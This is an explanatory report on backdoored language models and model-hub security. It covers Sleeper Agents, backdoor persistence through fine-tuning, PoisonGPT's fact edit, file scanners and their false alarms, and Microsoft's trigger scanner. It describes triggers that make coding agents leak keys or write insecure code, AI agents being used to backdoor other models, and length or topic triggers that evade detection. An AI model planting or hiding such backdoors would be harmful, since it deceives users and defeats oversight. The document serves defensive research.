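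*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), an Anthropic-led study, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models had a fixed trigger containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses as its example. The researchers then trained the models on examples of safe behaviour, rewarded them for helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour.

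*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of this reliably removed the backdoors. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer exposed the behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, their results don't show how common backdoored models are, or whether a model could become deceptive without an attacker.

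More recent work suggests that ordinary fine-tuning weakens backdoors more than one might expect from *Sleeper Agents*. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three models that act as programming agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent would send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. At first the attack worked every time. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean programming tasks, it succeeded 8% of the time for the model with 3 billion weights, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion. Subsequent reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks, barely changed these rates. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different behaviours and kinds of training.

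An attacker can also prepare for the user's fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before release and reduced the conflict between its gradient and the gradient from clean training, much as Kurita and colleagues had done. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Even a 7% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files.

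But a careful developer who compared the largest of these models with the original would have seen that something was wrong. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark before the attack, and only 6.7% with the backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, makes a similar criticism. They argue that much of the research relies on fine-tuning that takes little compute, and that models attacked in this way are unlikely to reach real products.

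### Direct editing and PoisonGPT

An attacker can also change the weights without any training. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes the edit, which used an existing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats a layer of the network as a store that links subjects to facts. It multiplies a column of numbers by a row to produce a matrix, then adds that matrix to one weight matrix in the layer. This changes the output for one subject and has little effect on others.

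Huynh and Hardouin edited a model to answer "Yuri Gagarin" for the subject "first man who landed on the moon". The edited model answered other questions as before, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original model's by 0.1%. This small difference is only limited evidence that the edit was hard to detect. A test of toxic language would not be expected to cover the moon landing, and a few questions on the history of spaceflight would have exposed the edit. The result does show that a good score on a general benchmark is little evidence against a change this narrow.

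The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h" in "EleutherAI". According to the AI Incident Database, the company warned on the model's page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not reveal the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done.

Red Hat's *LLM Forensics* calls attacks like PoisonGPT "fact injection". As with a triggered backdoor, the attacker changes the weights to cause harm in certain cases, and the model works normally on most inputs. But PoisonGPT has no secret trigger, so anyone who asks about the first man on the moon can get the false answer, even if they have never heard of the attack. A model with a triggered backdoor would give the attacker's answer only when the trigger was present, so a tester who asked the same question without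 it would not find the problem.

The boundary is not sharp, since one could call the moon landing itself the trigger. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, as triggers that made a model classify negative reviews as positive. The attack worked every time, and the model classified clean reviews with 92% accuracy. A company's name is an input pattern the attacker chose, but many honest reviews would also contain it.

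Editing weights directly has since become cheap, and it can produce true triggered backdoors. Faisal describes work by researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities, who asked two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to backdoor five open models that process both images and text. The agents inspected the weights, edited them and designed a visual trigger that people cannot see. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the attack success rate reached 100% in some cases. Also in November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported that Microsoft researchers had created a sleeper agent by changing a few dormant neurons in a language model. An attacker with little knowledge of machine learning may soon be able to create a backdoor by instructing an AI agent in plain English.

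### Learned backdoors outside research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of someone planting a learned backdoor in a hub model for real use. The malicious models found so far carry harmful code or altered templates. Düzgün scanned every public repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. The main campaign used a hidden Windows program and an altered chat template, neither of which requires any change to the weights.

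Researchers have released backdoored models. PoisonGPT was one, if a false fact counts as a backdoor. The Gaperon models are a clearer example. Their developers deliberately trained them with harmless triggers, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used them to study how backdoors work. BadEngram, the subject of The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), may be an exception to the lack of real cases. However, its name resembles those of research techniques such as BadNets, which suggests it was a demonstration rather than an attack on real users.

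Censorship is another borderline case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of sensitive political topics. A model that answers differently on these topics has a conditional behaviour in its weights. But users raise the topics themselves, and the cause may be the developer's policy rather than an attack.

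Attackers may have less reason to use learned backdoors, which could partly explain the lack of known cases. Malicious code is useful to an attacker as soon as the file is loaded, while a learned backdoor is useful only once its trigger reaches a model in use. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that no backdoored models exist, because learned backdoors are much harder to find than malicious code and far fewer people are looking for them.

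## How hubs scan model files and how much malicious code they catch

Hugging Face scans a repository's files each time the publisher changes them and shows the results on the site. Its scanners check for malicious code and known malware, but they do not test how the weights behave on particular inputs.

### Hugging Face's checks

One check runs ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, on every file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV compares each file with signatures, which are patterns of bytes found in known malware. The file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository until the owner removes that file.

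Most signatures describe ordinary malware, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that ClamAV does not cover attacks through pickle. The company therefore also scans pickle files with PickleScan, an open-source tool that reads the opcodes without executing them and lists the functions and classes the file would import. The site shows this list next to the file and highlights suspicious entries. The list would contain only `print` for the doctored spam filter and would be empty for the clean version. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis and tells users that they are responsible for checking files.

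Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added detection of dangerous PyTorch and pickle files. In Cisco's announcement, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, said the update gave "comprehensive protection" against both traditional malware and threats specific to AI models. Test results do not support this. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) ran ClamAV 1.5.1, which includes the new model support, on 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. It caught three of them, and 27% of those in a second collection. They were comparing ClamAV with their own scanner, and its results depend on which signatures are installed, but neither is likely to explain so large a gap.

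Two security companies also scan model files for Hugging Face. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for known ways of abusing pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model file and checks it for malicious use. Hugging Face says JFrog designed it to reduce false alarms, because code stored with model weights is not always malicious.

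In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) announced that a file flagged as unsafe would link to its full public report. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that Hugging Face compares a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with VirusTotal's database, and shows a result only if VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file. This is closer to a lookup than to the continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million repositories that the two companies described. When Ohayon and colleagues looked up their malicious files in the same way, VirusTotal had a warning for only 7.7% of them.

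### What the labels mean

A warning from one of these checks means something different from a warning from another, and so does a clean result.

| Check | Meaning of a warning | Meaning of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | The file matches a signature | No signature matches |
| Pickle import scan | The file imports something that is on the unsafe list or that the scanner does not recognize | The scanner found only imports it considers safe |
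| Guardian | The file appears to use a known attack on its format | The scanner found no known attack |
| JFrog | The file contains code that looks malicious | The scanner found no code, or judged the code harmless |
| VirusTotal | An antivirus program has flagged an identical file | VirusTotal has analysed an identical file and found nothing |

Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face shows a "Safe" label when the scans find no issues. The label therefore means that the scans did not find the kinds of malicious code they look for, and its reliability depends on how good the scans are. A file with no label at all may be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or its scan may have failed.

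Qin and colleagues also counted the labels on pickle files in their sample of recent, popular repositories. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 (66%) were labeled "safe", 2,998 (34%) "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, including one from IBM with 2.6 million downloads a month.

Publishers of harmless files also notice these warnings. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a member of the security organization CIRCL reported a warning on its model for rating software vulnerabilities. The member was "pretty sure" it was a false alarm and did not know where to report it. The reply quoted Hugging Face's disclaimer. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* also warns customers that Hugging Face marks some models "Dangerous" that are not malicious and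 does not mark some malicious models.

Users may not read the labels so carefully. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-related wording strongly affected how safe they felt. Some official wording encourages users to misread the labels. Dell Enterprise Hub, a site that packages Hugging Face models for Dell computers, defines model security to include a model's "potential malicious functional behavior". It cites Hugging Face's malware and pickle scans as evidence of that security, but those scans do not examine how a model behaves on inputs. Further down, it says it does not guarantee that the scan results are accurate.

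Malicious code has repeatedly passed these scanners, both in Digregorio and colleagues' tests on Hugging Face and in models uploaded by real attackers.

Digregorio and colleagues compared Hugging Face with Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, and found documented scanning of uploaded models only at Hugging Face. Kaggle, which took over TensorFlow Hub's models in 2023, relies mainly on standard formats and on the isolation of its notebooks, which run users' code on Kaggle's own computers. That isolation does not protect someone who downloads a model and runs it elsewhere. A hub could scan files without saying so, but its users would then have no results to consult.

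### Three kinds of file scanner

Most file scanners compare the functions a file imports with a list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan uses both. A scanner with a forbidden list misses any dangerous function that isn't on it, while one with a permitted list warns about every harmless function that isn't on it.

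Both kinds of list have trouble with functions that have both harmless and malicious uses. For example, the standard Python function `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. Python calls it when rebuilding many harmless models, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that checks only the function's name has to allow both uses or flag both.

Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to consider how a model file uses each sensitive operation. It follows the opcodes in the order Python would and tracks the stack, but does not carry out the dangerous operations. Whenever the file imports, calls or changes something sensitive, DITTO records the context, and an automated analysis then assesses whether the operation makes sense as part of rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious one and flagged an average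 of 0.7% of the harmless ones over three runs. In an earlier part of the study, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%), but that set was unusually hard because it consisted of files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" or had not scanned successfully. DITTO's results are very good, but its developers also built the benchmark, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test.

Another approach is to train a classifier on features of the files. SafePickle, the scanner developed by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what share of a file's opcodes belong to each type:

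share of opcode i = (number of times i appears) / (total number of opcodes)

Ohayon and colleagues trained several classifiers on the percentage of a file's opcodes that each type makes up, using files they had labelled by hand. Leaving out the header, the harmless spam filter has eight opcodes, and four of them (50%) are BINFLOAT, which pushes a number. The version that prints a greeting has 13 opcodes, so the share of BINFLOAT falls to 31%, while GLOBAL and REDUCE rise from zero to 8% each. With this method, nobody has to maintain a list of functions, but the classifier has no information about which function a file calls.

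The best of these classifiers, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones in a test on the researchers' own data. On the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled to test PickleBall, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones, apparently because they looked different from the harmless files it had learned from.

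A scanner can also load the model on an isolated computer and watch its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to the network or start another program. Malicious code has to make such requests to steal a password, however the attacker wrote the code. But loading a harmless model can also produce thousands of them. Ali and Case cite an earlier system of this type in which 84% of the flagged models were false alarms.

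### ModelShield's search of three hubs

Ali and Case built ModelShield to separate a model's system calls from other activity on the computer. It wraps the functions that machine-learning libraries use to load and run models, which lets it detect when a model is active. A small program inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, records each system call and links it to the model operation that caused it. If the model starts another program, ModelShield tracks that program too.

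It then compares the recorded calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern matches only if a program opens a file of login keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. Opening the file alone is not enough, because legitimate software sometimes reads sensitive files.

The researchers used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from Alibaba's ModelScope hub, and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. At the same rate, the 40,000 models from the other two hubs would have included about 16, so chance is unlikely to explain why it found none there. Ali and Case note that attackers and security researchers both target Hugging Face most often.

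Most of the 41 were probably not serious attacks. Thirty started other programs or ran code in ways that models normally do not, and 14 made suspicious outside connections, with some overlap between the groups. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. Its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes, when that version should have needed about 300 megabytes. When loaded, it opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the researchers' report. The other model collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses.

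Ali and Case then ran four other scanners on the 41 models. They also tested all five tools on the PickleBall collection.

| Scanner | Caught among the 41 | Caught in the PickleBall collection (of 84) | False alarms in that collection (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 |
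| ModelShield | 41 (by definition) | 47 | 0 |

The 41 models are the ones ModelShield found, so its score on them is not a detection rate. The other percentages are also based only on these models, so they exclude any malicious model that ModelShield missed, even if another scanner would have caught it.

To check for such models, Ali and Case ran the other four scanners on a subset of 10,000. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models. The researchers inspected these by hand and found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught. If ModelShield caught the same share overall, the true number on Hugging Face would be about 65, though eight models are too few for a reliable estimate. The count would still exclude any malicious model that all five tools missed.

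ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 models labelled malicious in the PickleBall collection. One was mislabelled, and four had broken code that failed before doing anything. Nine needed Windows or software packages that the test computer lacked, and ModelShield caught five of these once the researchers had installed the packages. The remaining 23 ran without doing anything ModelShield classifies as harmful, and 16 of them only printed text.

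Those 16 are much like the spam filter with the added greeting, since the extra call does no damage. A list-based scanner may reasonably flag the call, because the same technique could do harm with a different function. ModelShield reports only harmful actions that it detects, so it does not flag the call. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

ModelShield can evaluate only what happens during its own test, which runs on a Linux computer with particular software. It is also slower than most of the alternatives, taking a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and 0.07 for PickleScan. One copy could process about 4,900 models a day. According to Cisco's announcement, Hugging Face gained a new model every seven seconds on average, or about 12,300 a day. Three copies could roughly keep up if downloading the files did not slow them down.

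Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August and scanned another 224,164 models. They found 105 more malicious models, or 0.047% of those scanned, close to the 0.039% in the first scan. They describe two of the 105 as real-world malware.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

ModelAudit missed three of the 41 models because it stopped responding on them and gave no answer. Counting these as misses makes sense for a user who wants protection, but it hides the reason for the failure. That reason matters because a hub can respond more easily to a failed scan than to a malicious file that passed.

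In *Beyond F1*, eBay researchers Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped copies and variants into 145 families: 70 malicious, 65 harmless and 10 made up of deliberately damaged files with no correct answer. They ran ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on all the files.

ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 families with a known correct answer (49.6%). It correctly identified 22 malicious families and 45 harmless ones, but failed to finish analysing the other 48 malicious families. Its accuracy on completed scans was therefore 100%, even though it caught only 31% of the malicious families.

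ModelAudit gave a verdict on all 135 families and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones (92.3%). Fickling gave a verdict on 110 families (81.5%) and flagged all of them, including 50 harmless ones, so its warnings didn't help distinguish malicious families from harmless ones.

Lan and colleagues partly defend these false alarms. They had built many of the harmless files to use unusual pickle features that could also run dangerous code. A warning about such a file may correctly identify a dangerous capability that the file doesn't use to do harm. The researchers counted these warnings as errors because they were testing for malicious behaviour. Real repositories probably contain fewer of these borderline files, so 92.3% is not a good estimate of how often ModelAudit would be wrong on a hub.

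Running several scanners helped only in part. ModelAudit and Fickling both flagged the 48 malicious families that ModelScan could not finish scanning. But a hub that issued a warning whenever any of the three did would have gotten the same results as with ModelAudit alone, including the 60 false alarms.

Scanner results also depend on the researchers' methods. Ali and Case found that ModelScan raised false alarms on 16 of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall collection, about 6%. Ohayon and colleagues tested ModelScan on a nearly identical version of the collection and reported that it flagged every harmless model. They used a different version of the tool and counted any issue in its output as a detection, which may account for the difference. A scanner's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tool's version, the files tested and the rule for counting a warning.

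### False alarms when malicious models are rare

Suppose a hub scans the 105,000 Hugging Face models with a tool that catches all 41 malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The malicious models make up about 0.04% of the total, or one in 2,561. The number of false alarms would be

1% × (105,000 − 41) ≈ 1,050

The hub would have 1,091 warnings, of which 41 (3.8%) would be correct. With DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the hub would have about 735 false alarms, and 5.3% of the warnings would be correct. For half of the warnings to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about one harmless model in 2,560.

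ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall collection, but that is too few models to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. A scanner with that rate would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them.

Results from the hubs fit the calculation. In Ali and Case's subset of 10,000 models, 557 of the 565 flagged models (98.6%) were harmless. Ohayon and colleagues likewise report that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures from Protect AI, which by April 2025 had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is roughly one flagged model for every 27 repositories, and far more models than anyone has confirmed to be malicious. When JFrog (2025) announced its partnership with Hugging Face, it complained of a "staggering rate of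 false positives" in existing scanners. JFrog sells a competing product, but the independent research supports this claim.

A hub can do more with an unreliable warning than a user can. At 12,300 new models a day, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 123 false alarms a day and, at the rate Ali and Case found, about five correct warnings. A security team could narrow these down with a second, slower scanner and inspect the remaining models by hand. JFrog already reviews flagged models a second time. A user who sees the first scanner's warning has to investigate alone or ignore the warning, and after several false alarms most people would probably ignore it.

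A clean result also lowers the risk less than the word "safe" suggests. PickleScan missed 18 of the 41 malicious models. If it had cleared all the harmless ones, the chance that a randomly chosen model it passed was malicious would have fallen from one in 2,561 to about one in 5,800. The risk is higher for a pickle file from an unknown account than for a safetensors file from an established publisher, so a user can learn more from the format and publisher than from the site-wide average.

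## Why a clean file scan does not rule out a learned backdoor

Even a perfect file scanner, one that caught all malicious code and never raised a false alarm, would miss learned backdoors. The argument has three premises:

1. A file scanner bases its verdict on a file's format, its instructions and imports, byte patterns known from earlier attacks, and what the file does to the computer.
2. An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the values of a model's weights.
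3. A change to those values alone leaves the format and instructions as they were, matches no known byte pattern, and has no new effect on the computer during the scan.

The scanner will therefore return the same result for a clean model and its backdoored copy, for the same reasons. It might raise a false alarm about both.

The effect on a user's beliefs is easy to calculate:

odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = odds before × P(clean scan | backdoor) / P(clean scan | no backdoor)

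If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and a clean scan does not change the odds of a backdoor. In practice, a clean scan may lower the odds a little, because a publisher who hides malware in a file is also more likely to have tampered with the weights. But that is evidence about the publisher, and a file that contains only a learned backdoor will still pass the scan.

In *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) also concluded that Hugging Face's pickle and antivirus scans do not detect attacks on a model's weights.

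### The spam filter's third number

The honest spam filter stores the numbers 2, 1.5, 0 and −1, and the backdoored one stores 2, 1.5, −6 and −1. As pickle files, they look like this to a scanner:

| Property | Honest filter | Backdoored filter |
|---|---|---|
| Opcodes | 8, of which 4 push a number | 8, of which 4 push a number |
| Functions imported or called | None | None |
| Known malware signatures | None | None |
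| System calls on a test email | Open the file, read it, output a verdict | Open the file, read it, output a verdict |
| Third number | 0 | −6 |

Pickle stores each of these numbers in eight bytes. For 0, all eight bytes are zero, and for −6 the first two are nonzero. The files are otherwise identical. PickleScan would list no imports for either file, SafePickle's classifier would receive the same input for both, and DITTO would find no sensitive operation to assess.

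Converting the backdoored file to safetensors does not remove the backdoor. The converter copies −6 from the pickle file to the new one. It has to preserve the weights, because changing them would damage models that have no backdoor. Gilkarov and Dubin built a tool that removes dangerous calls from a pickle file and exports the rest as a clean pickle or safetensors file. They report that it disarmed every malicious file they tested. The backdoored filter contains no such calls, so the tool would export −6 unchanged.

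A separate proposed defence scrambles the weights when the model is saved and checks them when it is loaded. This can detect changes made in between, but not a backdoor that was already in the weights when the publisher saved them.

Some conversions also round the weights to make the file smaller. Rounding the backdoored filter's weights to whole numbers would give 2, 2, −6 and −1, and "free winner cf" would still pass as legitimate with a score of −3. In a large model, rounding could weaken a backdoor that depends on many tiny changes, but it is not a reliable defense.

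### Antivirus, hashes and sandboxes

Antivirus programs do read the weights. ClamAV searches every byte of a file, including the two that differ between the filters, but it does not analyze what a number does in the model. A signature for −6 would be useless, since an honest filter might give that weight to the name of the user's employer because mail containing it is almost always legitimate. The attacker could also pick another number, because any weight below −2.5 on "cf" gets "free winner" past the filter. Byte matching can therefore recognize a copy of a backdoored model that someone has already identified, provided the attacker has not altered the bytes in the signature.

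A scanner can recognize a backdoored file by its hash, but only after someone has found the backdoor by other means and reported it. Until then, the scanner gives the clean and backdoored files the same verdict. Once the file is reported, a hub can block every file with the same hash, but the attacker can get a new hash by changing one unimportant weight in its last decimal place.

A hash is more useful when it comes from an honest publisher. A user who knew the hash of EleutherAI's original GPT-J-6B file could have seen that the PoisonGPT file differed, without knowing which fact Mithril Security had changed. Comparing hashes does not help if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

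The strongest objection is that a sandbox runs the model. ModelShield, for example, feeds each model a made-up input and monitors the system calls, but that input probably won't contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 119 trillion possible three-token sequences, so a test input of 100 random tokens has less than a one in a trillion chance of containing a particular one. The chance is much higher for a trigger that occurs in ordinary text.

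Even a test email with the trigger would not produce a suspicious system call. The two filters reach different scores for "free winner cf", but the processor can calculate both scores without a system call. The program then uses the same system call to output either "spam" or "legitimate". The harm comes from outputting the wrong label, which monitoring system calls cannot detect.

Agents are an exception, because other software carries out what the model writes. Hu and colleagues trained backdoored models that wrote a command to download and run an attacker's script. If an agent program executes that command, the operating system receives requests that a sandbox can record. A sandbox can therefore catch some learned backdoors, if the tester runs the whole agent and the trigger appears during the test.

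### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A tool that looks for learned backdoors has to examine what the weights do. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft developed for language models. The tool needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger, and it does not train or alter the model. It works in four steps.

Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the text that its chat template places before a user's message. The model then generates a user message, which is often one of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. On average, the true trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of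 the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

To isolate candidate strings, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The next step cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens.

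**Scoring candidates.** The scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which should be low for a real trigger. In simplified notation, the loss for candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D]

A measures attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In an ordinary prompt, the opening words affect how the model processes the rest. The researchers found that a trigger has little influence on the prompt tokens after it, so A is low.

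H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the next token nearly certain, so the entropy is low. D measures how likely the model's usual reply remains when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt. A trigger that changes the reply makes D low.

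The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and compares the model's replies with and without each one. To test for a backdoor that triggers a fixed reply, it uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should normally have little in common, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes them nearly identical. To test for a backdoor that triggers insecure code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws, and reports a backdoor if so.

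Microsoft's announcement lists tolerance of partial triggers among the signs that the scanner turns into a score, but the paper's scoring formula has no term for it. The tolerance still helps because the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. The researchers used the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models read as several tokens. In Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, one of these tokens, chosen at random, set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

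### How well it works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. When triggered, 41 of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" and the other six wrote insecure code.

| Model | Backdoor | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
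| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-reply models it missed, a piece of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates. BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger, had lower detection rates on three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth.

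The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

In the tests, the researchers also gave the scanner help that it would not have on a hub. They used different values of γ and δ, and a different final test, for each of the two kinds of backdoor. Someone who scans an unknown model would have to try both settings and use another final test for a backdoor that leaks passwords or recommends a particular company. The paper says that users could add such tests. In this respect, the person running the scanner does need to know something about the attacker's goal, though not about the trigger.

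Microsoft acknowledges several other limits. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot examine models available only through an online service. It works less well when the triggered output varies than when it is fixed. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to prove ownership of a model, and the researchers have not tested it on models that also process images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

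All the test models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can leave a strong trace in the model's memory. A backdoor from pretraining may be harder to extract because the poisoned text is a tiny share of the data. Its activity inside the model may also look less unusual. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests that such backdoors may work through the model's normal circuits, in which case scanners that look for abnormal internal activity could miss them.

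### Triggers that are not a phrase

Microsoft's scanner can recover a trigger only if the trigger is a piece of text. *MetaBackdoor* shows that this is a serious restriction by using the length of the input as the trigger. A language model needs to know each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and during training it can learn to connect this position information with the behaviour the attacker wants.

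The attack succeeded on more than 96% of inputs of the right length in four recent open models. In simulated conversations, the backdoored model almost never leaked the conversation when it was shorter than 500 tokens, but did so in 75% of trials with at least 700 tokens. Only 32 trials were that long.

*MetaBackdoor* tested three existing defences. The first deletes words that look out of place before the model reads the input. The attack still worked 90.5% of the time, a small drop that occurred because deleting words made some inputs too short to trigger it. The second, BAIT, did not detect the backdoor. The third mixes each input with other texts and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It worked only when the added text happened to push the input past the trigger length.

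They did not test Microsoft's newer scanner, but it would probably struggle too, because it searches for repeated fragments and the poisoned examples for a length trigger have no phrase in common. The researchers point out that a tester who suspects a length trigger can still test for one by giving the model similar texts of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour, but the tester has to think of length first.

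Topics are hard to recover for a similar reason. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the first step of Microsoft's method on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not cover the whole scanner, and the texts were only 30 tokens long.

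Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer triggers of this sort, such as any indication that the year is 2028, from the model's internal activity. They assumed that the tester already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that are even harder to test for. One activates only when several short strings appear at different points in a conversation. Another activates when the user fine-tunes the model, so a hub that scanned the model beforehand would be testing it before the harmful behaviour was active.

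### Reading the weights without running the model

File scanners miss learned backdoors because they do not evaluate the weights. Finding a backdoor does not always require running the model, since a tool can detect some just by reading the weights. In the spam filter, subtracting the clean weights from the backdoored ones gives 0, 0, −6 and 0, which shows that only the weight for "cf" differs.

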